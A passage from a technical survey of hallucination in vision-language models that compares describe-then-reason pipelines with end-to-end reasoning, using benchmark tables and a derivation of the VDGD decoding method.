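Zhao and colleagues then lowered the probability of words with low scores. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 56.2% to 53.0%, but the captions also got shorter. The number of invented objects per hundred tokens barely changed, from 16.2 to 16.0. On MMHalBench, a test with open-ended answers, the method scored more than twice as high as the next-best method, although that result comes from only 96 questions and a single GPT-based judge. Its results on the other benchmarks were mixed at best.

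These fading scores come from captions written without reasoning, so the image loses influence over a plain description too as the text grows. Fading is therefore a reason to keep the output short or have the model record important details early. It gives no reason to prefer a long description to a short piece of reasoning.

### Deleting or swapping the image partway through

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the image while the model is still writing. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with up to 38 billion parameters. In all eight, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined. They then deleted every visual token from the model's memory at a chosen point and let it finish its answer. The table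 gives answer accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | Deleted after 200 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, WeMath | 72.01 | 64.83 | 70.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.56 | 27.90 | 45.98 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B, MMStar | 72.87 | 71.87 | 72.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, HallusionBench | 75.71 | 74.24 | 75.60 |

Deleting the image after about 200 tokens lowered most models' scores only slightly, partly because many answers had already ended by then, especially on HallusionBench. On LogicVista, where Qwen3-VL-32B was often still generating at that point, it lost more than five points. But InternVL-3.5-8B lost little on WeMath, even though a good share of its answers ran past the deletion. By that stage a model seems to have extracted most of the visual information it will use, so its fading attention to the image looks more like a sign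 that perception is finished than like a fault.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's early perception is wrong. They let a model reason about one image, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and at the same moment replaced the image with a near-identical one that has a different right answer. A model that looked again should detect the change.

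The models mostly failed to notice when the image was swapped for another. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw the second image from the start, but 34.1% after a swap. The ordinary "Instruct" version fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. The more of its earlier reasoning the Thinking model kept, the worse it did. Its accuracy returned to 85.4% when the request to check came from the user as a new message, so it could see the change. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, its accuracy after a swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is causal evidence that too little attention to the image lowers accuracy, at least when the text and the image disagree.

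These figures measure accuracy, and the false statements in the experiment were true of the first picture, so the reasoning didn't invent them. The swap does show that, late in a long chain of reasoning, a model relies heavily on its own earlier text. In ordinary use the photo stays the same, so ignoring it late in the chain does no harm if the model read it correctly at the beginning. But if the model mistook the edge of the board for a blade in its second sentence, writing "let me check the figure" in its twentieth probably won't correct the error.

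### Which sentences contain the inventions

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) suggest that hallucination depends more on the content of reasoning than on its length. They asked R1-Onevision-7B to describe pictures in detail and split the thinking that came before each description into segments. GPT-5 labelled each segment as normal or "divergent", meaning that the model was associating ideas, and three graduate students checked the labels. Divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. In the kitchen example, "the board holds one green tomato" would be a normal step, and "someone is about to make a salad, so there will be a knife" would be a divergent one.

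This is the best support for the first premise because it identifies something that reasoning does and a plain description need not do. The labels may exaggerate the gap, since a sentence about something that isn't in the picture is more likely to look like an association. But Ma and colleagues also intervened by making words with high uncertainty about the image less likely during steps that an entropy score marked as divergent. This cut the share of outputs with an invented object by 30% for R1-Onevision, and from 23.8% to 16.0% for GRIT-3B, another reasoning model.

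In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning chains sentence by sentence and did not limit the check to objects. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes its own description of the image, then labels each step of the chain as perception or reasoning, and each perception step as faithful or unfaithful. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception steps labeled unfaithful. To test the judge, two of the researchers annotated 300 chains by hand. The judge's counts of perception steps had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs, and its counts of unfaithful perception steps had a correlation of 0.69.

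In the correction method, a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first unfaithful step. The reasoning model then rewrites that step, making up to three attempts, and continues from there. All figures are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Unfaithful steps before | After | Accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
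| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

On MMVP, OpenVLThinker had the most unfaithful steps and the highest accuracy, while MM-Eureka had the fewest unfaithful steps and the lowest accuracy. Correcting OpenVLThinker's visual claims lowered its accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues give examples of right answers that follow from false claims about the image, but these examples don't show how often this happens.

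The drop in unfaithful steps may be somewhat overstated, because one Claude model corrects the steps and another grades them, and the two could miss the same errors. Claude also perceives images more accurately than a 7-billion-parameter model does. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps on MMVP, the rate of unfaithful steps fell only to 6.5%, and accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 33.3%.

About 60% of the flagged steps were corrected within three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues suspect that the rest failed because the model could not perceive the relevant visual details. If so, asking the model for a description first would produce the same mistake in the description.

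Such misreadings seem to be common. *HopChain* (2026) found that perception errors were the largest group of failures in long chains of thought, ahead of errors of reasoning, knowledge and hallucination. Its categories are narrower than this report's definition of a hallucinated detail, which also covers perception errors such as calling a green tomato red. For such errors, it makes little difference whether the model is reasoning or describing. However, *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) suggests one way reasoning could cause misreadings. When models switched from direct answers to reasoning, their attention shifted to parts of the image irrelevant to the question, and correct answers were associated with more attention to the relevant parts. A model describing the image without knowing the question could easily focus on the wrong parts too.

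### Newer and larger models

Newer and larger models still make too little use of the image late in a reasoning chain. In Shi and colleagues' swap test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost 39.4 points and the 235-billion-parameter version lost 54.6, so greater size, if anything, made the problem worse. In Sammani and Deligiannis's measurements, attention to the image peaked higher in larger models than in smaller ones but still faded.

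It is much less clear whether newer reasoning models also invent more than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues found that reasoning models invent more, but they compared descendants of Qwen2.5-VL with at most 7 billion parameters. In Shi and colleagues' tests without an image swap, reasoning models did better. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the Instruct version, and the 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar gap. But these were mostly mathematical and scientific questions, where good reasoning can make up for poor perception, and accuracy would not reveal whether a model invented more details while reasoning. The swap test doesn't include closed models because it requires replacing the image partway through an answer, which their providers don't allow.

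## Reasoning with both the description and the image

Late in a long chain of reasoning, models rely heavily on what they have already written, as the image-swap experiments showed. The mildest describe-then-reason pipeline tries to take advantage of this. The model first writes a description, which then stays in the prompt beside the image while the model answers. In the notation for a VLM's next word, this adds one term, d for the description:

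y_t ~ p( · | v, d, x, y_<t )

Because the visual tokens v stay in the input, the second premise applies in its looser form, that the reasoner adds nothing the image doesn't support. The description is only additional text, which the model can ignore.

### Asking for a description first

The simplest way to get a description is to ask for one. A prompt can request a free-form caption or a scene graph, as in Compositional Chain-of-Thought (Mitra et al.). LLaVA-CoT doesn't need to be asked, because it has learned to write a tagged caption before its reasoning. A scene graph leaves less room for guessing than a free-form caption, but it can still list a knife that isn't in the image. Tags mark where the caption ends, but the model can still put inferences inside it.

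Cheng and colleagues compared captions and scene graphs on four VLMs, using nine groups of questions from four benchmarks. The prompts for both kinds of description included the question. The table gives average answer accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No description | Caption first | Scene graph first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.4 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
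| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 56.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

Captions and scene graphs both helped every model, and the average difference between them was small. Scene graphs did better on questions about the relative positions of objects, where GPT-4o scored 63.2% with a scene graph and 57.9% with a caption. They were also longer, averaging 364 tokens compared with 139 for captions.

A model that describes an image first also writes more before it answers, and the extra text might help regardless of its content. A separate test by Cheng and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They removed the images from chains of reasoning that used them as intermediate steps, so the model had to go back to the original picture. Accuracy fell below that of answering the question directly. It rose again when they replaced the missing images with written descriptions, so the visual content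 of the steps seems to matter.

None of these results measures invented details, and another result suggests that accuracy is a poor proxy for them here. Cheng and colleagues rated by hand, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well the intermediate steps preserved the content of the image. These ratings barely correlated with accuracy (below 0.15), whereas ratings of how clearly the steps expressed the relevant visual logic correlated strongly with it (above 0.8). A gain in accuracy from describing first therefore doesn't show that the descriptions are true. The result also doesn't prove that false statements have no effect on accuracy, because a low fidelity rating can reflect omissions as well as false statements.

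### Where the reasoner gets its visual information

The second premise is about how the reasoner uses the description. Cheng and colleagues examined this inside LLaVA, which, like other VLMs, processes its input through a stack of layers. Without a description, LLaVA's attention to the image dropped to almost nothing after the 12th layer. With one, attention to the image was lower overall, but attention to the description stayed high in the deeper layers.

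Attention alone can't show what caused an answer, so the researchers also blocked the flow of information between parts of the input. In their example, LLaVA chose the wrong option without a description and the right one with it. Blocking the path between the question and the description in the layers before the 19th largely prevented the right answer, while blocking the path from the image made no difference.

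This is fairly direct evidence that a reasoner given both the description and the image can take its visual facts from the description, as the second premise requires. But the evidence comes from an early model, and the blocking result may not hold for many other questions. The evidence also doesn't rule out that the reasoner adds details from its language prior. A reasoner that takes so little from the image at this stage is unlikely to detect when the description is false.

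### The diagnosis behind VDGD

A pipeline can change how the model chooses each word, rather than leaving the model free to ignore the description. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method, Visual Description Grounded Decoding (VDGD), in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*. They wanted a method that would also work on charts and mathematical figures, where they argue that object-based formats such as scene graphs often work poorly.

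They began by asking why VLMs fail at questions that need reasoning. They tested six models built on 7-billion-parameter language models, and GPT-4 Turbo scored each response from 1 to 5 for factual correctness. Newer models and existing methods for reducing hallucination improved scores for describing AMBER's photographs, but scores on mathematics, charts and college-level questions barely changed.

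Ghosh and colleagues then tested description and reasoning separately. They had GPT-4 rewrite questions so that a model could answer them without the image, and the VLMs scored higher on these text-only versions than on the originals. The models also scored well when they only had to describe the images. The researchers concluded that the models can recognise what is in a picture and have the knowledge to reason about it, but fail to connect the two. They call this a "visual perception gap".

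The conclusion fits the results, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it seems. To make a question answerable without its image, GPT-4 has to pick out the relevant facts and put them into words, which is a large part of what the VLM found hard. According to the rewriting prompt printed in the paper, however, GPT-4 was to write a question that directs the model more strongly to the image, so it is unclear what the text-only versions contained. In another of the paper's tests, the models hallucinated more when describing charts and mathematical figures than when describing everyday photos. The claim that models describe images well is therefore weakest for the kinds of image on which their reasoning scores were low.

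Ghosh and colleagues also tested for the influence of language priors. For each word in a VLM's response, they gave the same text without the image to the VLM's underlying language model and recorded how highly it ranked that word. Words in CogVLM's image descriptions tended to rank lower than words in its answers to MATH-Vision, a set of competition problems with figures. They took this to mean that the model makes too little use of the image when it reasons. But correct reasoning would also produce high ranks, because once a solution contains "3 + 4 =", any competent language model will predict 7 without the figure.

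Ghosh and colleagues discarded improbable candidates for each next word and counted those left. On average, about one remained at ordinary words, but three or four remained at the start of hallucinated words, with similar and fairly low probabilities. This finding matters most for the method because, when several words are about equally likely, a description might settle which one the model should write.

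### How VDGD chooses a word

The VLM first describes the image. Its prompt includes the question and an instruction to list every object with its properties, count and relations, or all the numbers and text in a chart. The description then goes before the question, and the image stays in the input.

The model then answers one token at a time. At each step, VDGD keeps only the plausible candidates, those whose probability is at least a fraction α of the highest:

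p(w) ≥ α · max p

It then compares each surviving candidate w with the model's predictions along the prefix, the text that comes before the answer. At every position j in that text, the model had a probability p_j for each word that might come next. VDGD measures the distance between w and each of these predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and keeps the smallest:

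score(w) = min_j KL( onehot(w) ‖ p_j )

Here onehot(w) is a distribution that gives w a probability of 1 and every other word 0. This makes the formula much simpler than it looks. KL divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, and every word with probability 0 in the first distribution drops out, leaving one term:

KL( onehot(w) ‖ p_j ) = 1 · log( 1 / p_j(w) ) = −log p_j(w)

The smallest value of −log p_j(w) occurs where p_j(w) is largest. If m(w) is the highest probability that w received at any position in the prefix, then score(w) = −log m(w). VDGD replaces the candidates' original scores with −score(w) and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to add up to 1. The logarithm cancels, and the new probability is

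q(w) = m(w) ÷ (sum of m over all surviving candidates)

So among the words that pass the cut, VDGD favours the one to which the model gave the highest probability at any point in the prefix. The word's original probability no longer matters.

Suppose the description of the kitchen photo is "A bare chopping board with one green tomato on it", and the model has begun its answer with "On the board there is a". It gives "knife" a probability of 0.50, "tomato" 0.40 and "peeler" 0.05. With α at 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25, which excludes "peeler". While processing the description, the model gave "tomato" a probability of 0.80 after "one green". Its highest probability for "knife" was 0.10, after "with".

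| Candidate | Original probability | Highest in the prefix, m | Score, −log m | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| knife | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| tomato | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

Greedy decoding would have written "knife". With VDGD, the model writes "tomato".

The simplified formula also shows that VDGD favours a false word in the description as much as a true one. If the description had falsely mentioned a knife, and the model had given that word a probability of 0.80 as well, the two candidates would be tied. VDGD can even favour a word that the description doesn't contain, because m depends on the model's predicted probabilities, not only on the words it wrote. If "knife" had been a close second after "with", at 0.45, its new probability would be 0.36 even though the description doesn't mention a knife. A language prior can therefore enter through the description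 stage without being visible in the description.

VDGD can also make mistakes when a reasoning step produces a value that isn't in the description. For example, a description of a chart gives the heights of the bars but usually not their total. If the correct total and one of the heights are both plausible next numbers, VDGD will tend to choose the height.

### How much the description contributes

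Ghosh and colleagues evaluated VDGD mainly with the same 1-to-5 judge, which rates the factual correctness of answers and doesn't count invented details. With VDGD, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 1.65 to 2.19 on MathVista, a gain of 33% but still a poor score. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, Qwen2-VL, the newest family they tested, rose from 2.39 to 2.91, while CogVLM rose only from 1.66 to 1.71. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MMMU also rose, from 30.3% to 36.9%, and the average rating from five PhD students went from 2.02 to 2.37.

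VDGD adds a description and also alters the decoding, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of both changes. An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, measures their effects separately. The scores below are again from the GPT-4 judge, apparently on VaLLu, a set of 1,500 open-ended questions that the researchers compiled from seven existing benchmarks.

| Setting | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | InternLM-X | CogVLM |
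| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 2.03 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| Description added, ordinary decoding | 2.30 | 2.78 | 3.01 | 2.87 |
| Full VDGD | 2.64 | 3.16 | 3.45 | 3.01 |
| VDGD without the image | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| VDGD with GPT-4's descriptions | 2.91 | 3.37 | 3.65 | 3.44 |

For the six models in the full ablation, adding the description produced about a quarter to a half of the total gain, and the change in decoding produced the rest. This counts somewhat against the second premise for these models. If they had already followed the description closely, pushing them towards its words should have made little difference. However, the judge didn't record whether the errors that VDGD removed were invented details, and some may have been mistakes in reasoning.

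When given their descriptions without the image, all six models scored lower than they did with ordinary decoding and no description. The image evidently gave them information that their descriptions left out. The benefit therefore comes from having both, and these models would have answered fewer questions correctly under the strict version of the premise, which calls for reasoning from the description alone.

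GPT-4's descriptions gave the best scores, which suggests that the quality of the description limits how well the method works. These scores may be inflated, though, because the description prompt contains the question, so GPT-4 could have included the answer, and because the same version of GPT-4 then judged the results.

By default, Ghosh and colleagues also use Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), an existing technique, to generate the VLMs' own descriptions. VCD runs the model on a noisy copy of the image as well and subtracts the resulting word scores from the originals, to weaken whatever the model would have written without a clear view of the image. Without VCD, LLaVA-1.5's score with VDGD fell from 2.64 to 2.43.

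All of these models are old for late 2026, and stronger ones may connect images and reasoning well enough to gain much less. VDGD also needs the model's probabilities for every candidate at every position in the prefix, so it can't be used with most closed models. Ghosh and colleagues show two cases where a wrong description led to a wrong answer, and list the build-up of such errors as a problem for future work.

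### A partial replication

The most direct evidence on invented details comes from *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reran VDGD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using VDGD's official code, to compare it with a competing method, SID. SID deliberately makes the model hallucinate by leaving it only the parts of the image it attends to least, then subtracts the resulting scores from the normal ones. The CHAIR columns show invented objects, and the POPE and MMBench columns show answer accuracy, all in per cent.

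| Method | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 49.6 | 14.4 | 88.8 | 79.1 | 64.4 |
| VDGD | 46.7 | 13.7 | 89.0 | 79.4 | 65.2 |
| SID | 44.2 | 12.2 | 89.3 | 83.3 | 65.0 |

VDGD reduced the share of captions with an invented object by 2.9 points, or about 15 captions out of 500. This measures invention directly, but the task was to describe the image in detail, so the model was in effect describing each picture twice. The result is weak evidence about what a model invents when it answers a harder question. Huo and colleagues did not rerun VDGD on MathVista or MMMU, where the original paper reported some of its largest gains.

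They identify POPE's adversarial questions as VDGD's weak point and suggest that the model's own descriptions may already contain the likely but absent objects. The results support this only when VDGD is compared with SID, which gained 4.2 points on those questions. VDGD's gain over greedy decoding was no smaller on adversarial questions than on random ones (0.3 points against 0.2), and both gains are tiny compared with the labelling errors in POPE.

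POPE may also be a poor test of VDGD, because its questions call for a "yes" or "no" answer. Image descriptions rarely contain either word, so the model's predictions at each word of the description give VDGD little basis for choosing between them.

In another experiment, Huo and colleagues added scores from a pass that kept the parts of the image with the most attention, instead of subtracting scores. Adversarial accuracy rose by only one point. Directly lowering the score of a likely but absent object seems to work better than giving more weight to what the model already attends to. Similarly, a description that correctly lists a board and a tomato does not include the fact that the knife is missing.

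### Clues from a separate caption model

VDGD relies on the same VLM to describe and to answer, so it can't correct something that the VLM consistently misreads. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *VCGD*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, bring in a second model. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a numbered list of visual clues that would help with a given question. The answering model then computes its scores for each next word twice, once from the image and once from the clues without the image, and mixes them:

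score = (1 − α) · score from the image + α · score from the clues

Here, α measures how well the listed clues match the picture on average, as scored by FG-CLIP, a relative of CLIP. It is different from VDGD's cut-off. If the match is poor, α falls towards 0 and the clues lose their influence. The model also can't write a word that is implausible in the image pass, however strongly the clues suggest it.

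VCGD therefore combines a description-only reasoner with an ordinary end-to-end one, so evidence from the image can override the clues. It fits the looser version of the second premise better than VDGD does, because details invented from the clues alone are checked against the image. This protection is incomplete, since one false clue in a list of ten good ones barely changes the average. If the VLM also associates chopping boards with knives, "knife" will probably be plausible in the image pass too.

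Chen and colleagues report hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench, so their evidence is closer to the question than VDGD's scores on reasoning benchmarks.

| Answering model | Hallucination rate, greedy (%) | With VCGD (%) | MMVP accuracy, greedy (%) | With VCGD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52.0 | 49.0 | 30.6 | 37.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 34.0 | 31.3 | 40.6 | 47.5 |
| InternVL-26B | 33.3 | 31.2 | 48.0 | 55.9 |

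The accuracy gains are considerable, but the hallucination rates fall by only two or three points, or two or three answers per model on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions. An earlier method called CODE, which contrasts the model's predictions with its own description of the image, had a slightly lower hallucination rate on InternVL-26B (30.2%).

It is also hard to tell what produced the gains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is newer than the models it assists and may simply perceive images better. The published comparison doesn't include its score when it answers the questions alone. Chen and colleagues do compare InternVL-26B's results when it is given clues from trained and untrained caption models, but that table appears to contain copying errors. The row for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model matches InternVL-26B's results without clues on all six measures, and three figures in the row for the untrained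 3-billion-parameter model match a row for LLaVA-1.5-13B in another table.

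## Reasoning from the description alone

In description-only answering, the strict form of the pipeline, the reasoner receives only the description, not the image. It can't misread the edge of the chopping board as a blade, but it can still add a knife from its language prior. The chance that such a guess is right depends on how often the describer leaves things out.

Suppose the description is just "a chopping board with a green tomato on it". Either there is no knife or the describer left it out, and the reasoner can't look to find out. If the describer never invents knives, the probability that one is there is

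P(knife | no mention) = P(knife) × P(omitted) ÷ [P(knife) × P(omitted) + P(no knife)]

If 40% of such photos show a knife and the describer misses one knife in ten, the chance that a knife is present when the description mentions none is 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or about 6%. If the describer misses half of them, the chance is 25%. At 25%, advising the parent to check for a knife may be sensible. But a reasoner that writes "put away the knife beside the tomato" has hallucinated a detail from its language prior, even though nothing in the photo was misread.

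### What models do when they cannot see

The tendency to fill gaps is easiest to observe when a model gets no image, because any visual details it describes must be invented. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without attaching any. Across 20 categories of question, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included number plates, expiry dates and medical findings.

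By guessing, four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. Questions in newer tests can be much harder to guess. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the visual material and 6.6% without it. When asked without the visual material what had created a muddy channel and what the evidence was, it still cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs as if it had seen them. The published examples are all blind answers that passed, so they don't show how often the model did this.

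A reasoner in a pipeline is better off than these models because it has a description and is usually told so in its prompt. Being told may matter, since GPT-5.1's accuracy fell markedly when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess. They take this as a sign that it was answering more conservatively, but they infer this from accuracy, and a less accurate model doesn't necessarily invent less. Some pipelines also give the reasoner an alternative to guessing. The prompt in *SeeingEye* (2025) lets the reasoner report that the description is insufficient and ask for more.

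### Changing one half of the pipeline at a time

Prism, the 2024 testing framework, shows how much each half of the pipeline contributes to answer accuracy. Qiao and colleagues used MMStar, partly because its questions are unlikely to be in the training data and require both perception and reasoning. They first kept GPT-3.5 Turbo as the reasoner and changed the describer. Each describer got a hint about what to look for and could write up to 512 tokens. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with each describer's accuracy when it answered end to end.

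| Describer | End to end | Its description, answered by GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 57.1 | 48.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 56.2 | 44.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 51.6 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4V | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (Vicuna) | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.1 | 38.1 |

Weaker models did better with an outside reasoner, while stronger ones did worse. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the language model inside each VLM. Small ones reason poorly, so handing the reasoning to GPT-3.5 helps them, but GPT-4o already reasons better than GPT-3.5. However, InternLM-XComposer2 has only about 7 billion parameters and lost more than any other model in the table, so size isn't the whole explanation.

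These scores count a refusal as a wrong answer. In a separate comparison, each refusal was replaced by a random choice among four options, which is right a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.1 to 0.6 points higher there with the four describers that appear in both comparisons. So unless something else differed between the runs, it refused no more than two or three questions in a hundred. But it got about six in ten wrong when it worked from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, so it seems to have answered many questions with too little information, or with false information.

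The researchers then did the reverse, keeping the descriptions and changing the reasoner.

| Reasoner | GPT-4o's descriptions | LLaVA-NeXT-34B's | LLaVA-1.5-7B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.7 | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.9 | 48.4 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 57.8 | 45.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.3 | 47.7 | 38.5 |

Stronger reasoners did better than weaker ones when working from GPT-4o's descriptions, but not from LLaVA-1.5-7B's. Even a strong reasoner can't recover information missing from the description. GPT-4o did almost as well reasoning from its own descriptions as it did end to end, so most of the loss when GPT-3.5 reasoned from them came from GPT-3.5 being a weaker reasoner, not from separating description and reasoning.

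Prism's describers failed mainly by stating falsehoods, such as that a prominent object was "not visible", by leaving out details, or by ignoring the instruction about what to describe. The reasoners made logical errors, lacked knowledge, or occasionally wrote hints that strayed from the question and misled the describer. Omissions are the easiest of these failures to reduce. When Qiao and colleagues joined the descriptions by GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, accuracy rose to 50.3%, from 47.9% with GPT-4V alone and 44.1% with Gemini Pro alone. The gain was larger on questions about fine detail, while scores on the overall scene fell slightly. A joined description omits less, but it also contains both models' inventions, and we can't tell from accuracy scores whether those affected the answers.

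Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a later test with newer models and mostly mathematical questions. They used it to motivate a training method called CapPO in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model without vision answered questions from the ViRL39K collection, using captions written by Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes.

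| Size of the describer (parameters) | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer accuracy (%) | 66.1 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 75.3 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that good captions can replace the image. The reasoner evidently did well with captions, but the comparison includes no scores for answering from the image or from the question alone, so it is unclear how much the captions contributed. The captions may also have contained some of the solution. In CapPO's training data, the captioner receives the question and instructions to provide what the answer requires. If that was also true here, a larger captioner might have raised the score partly by solving more of the problem, as well as by describing the image more accurately.

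### Whether better descriptions or better reasoning would fix more errors

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, turned this kind of swap into a measurement, Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). It starts from the set F of questions that a model M gets wrong end to end on some benchmark. Two stronger reference models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna, then replace one half of the work at a time, and all descriptions are question-blind. For reference model i,

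P_i = questions in F that M gets right with a description by i

R_i = questions in F that i gets right from M's description, and also from the image

The second condition in R_i excludes questions that the reference model can't solve anyway. PARA pools the results of the two reference models (P = P_1 ∪ P_2, and likewise for R) and divides by the number of errors:

perceptual headroom = |P| ÷ |F|

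reasoning headroom = |R| ÷ |F|

One recovered error came from an economics question that asked for real GDP where two curves cross. Qwen3-VL-4B placed the crossing at 500 and answered 500. GPT-5.6-Luna's description placed it at 400, and Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 400 when given that description. The question therefore counts towards perceptual headroom.

Yang and colleagues tested four models on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. The table shows selected results as perceptual headroom / reasoning headroom, both as percentages of each model's errors.

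| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Llama-4-Scout | Gemma-3-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista | 24 / 9 | 15 / 6 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 9 |
| MathVerse | 21 / 34 | 20 / 29 | 19 / 21 | 19 / 23 |
| MMMU | 41 / 64 | 46 / 57 | 51 / 52 | 47 / 54 |
| MME | 55 / 70 | 38 / 47 | 55 / 53 | 79 / 51 |
| HallusionBench | 73 / 55 | 62 / 42 | 58 / 30 | 68 / 39 |

The two figures can add up to more than 100, because either a better description or a better reasoner can fix some of the same errors. On MME, a broad test of perception and cognition, better reasoning would help the Qwen models more, while better perception would help Gemma more. So you can't tell from a benchmark's name whether a given model is limited more by perception or by reasoning.

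MathVista is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, yet all four models had more to gain from better descriptions. Tu and colleagues reached a similar result by having GPT-5 classify Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista. It attributed 51.3% of them to perception. Judging from the overlap figures in PARA, however, about three-quarters or more of each model's MathVista errors remained whichever half the researchers replaced. Some of those questions may need details that a description written without seeing the question leaves out, or they may need both better descriptions and better reasoning.

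PARA also allows up to four attempts to correct each error through perception, but only two through reasoning. For each reference model, the target can answer from the description alone or from the description with the image, and success in either counts according to the main text (the appendix mentions only the version with the image). The extra attempts produce some lucky corrections, especially on HallusionBench, where the questions are yes/no and changing a wrong answer always makes it right. The high perceptual headroom there is therefore weak evidence that better descriptions would stop the models from inventing details.

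Neither figure is a net gain in accuracy, because PARA covers only questions that the model got wrong. A stronger model's description could also make some correct answers wrong.

### The same model in both roles

Measuring the effect of the split alone requires using the same model to describe and to reason. Otherwise, a gain may only show that one model is better than the other. There is also a theoretical reason to expect little gain. The describer derives its text from the image, so the text can't contain any information about the image that the image lacks. Any gain has to come from putting the information in a form that the model uses better.

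PARA's reasoning test assumes that a model's description preserves the visual information the model extracted from the image, so Yang and colleagues had to check this. Each of the four models answered once from the image and once from its own description, written without access to the question. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower from the description, depending on the model. Across all model-benchmark pairs, accuracy from the description closely followed accuracy from the image (R² = 0.97, with a slope above 0.90).

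That R² is less impressive than it looks, and the small average loss is the more useful result. The benchmarks range from easy to very hard, and any two reasonable ways of answering would do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones. Some of the agreement may also come from questions the models can guess from the text, which they would get right in both conditions.

Two other studies ran the same comparison and also tested a description known to be correct. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) used physics and geometry problems, with human-written captions as the correct descriptions. *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) used computer-generated scenes in which everyday objects appear in one of four corners. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent, with GPT-4o's result from Prism in the first row.

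| Model | Questions | From the image | From its own description | From a correct description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | MMStar | 61.6 | 61.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Geometry | 65.0 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Geometry | 39.4 | 35.0 | 46.4 |
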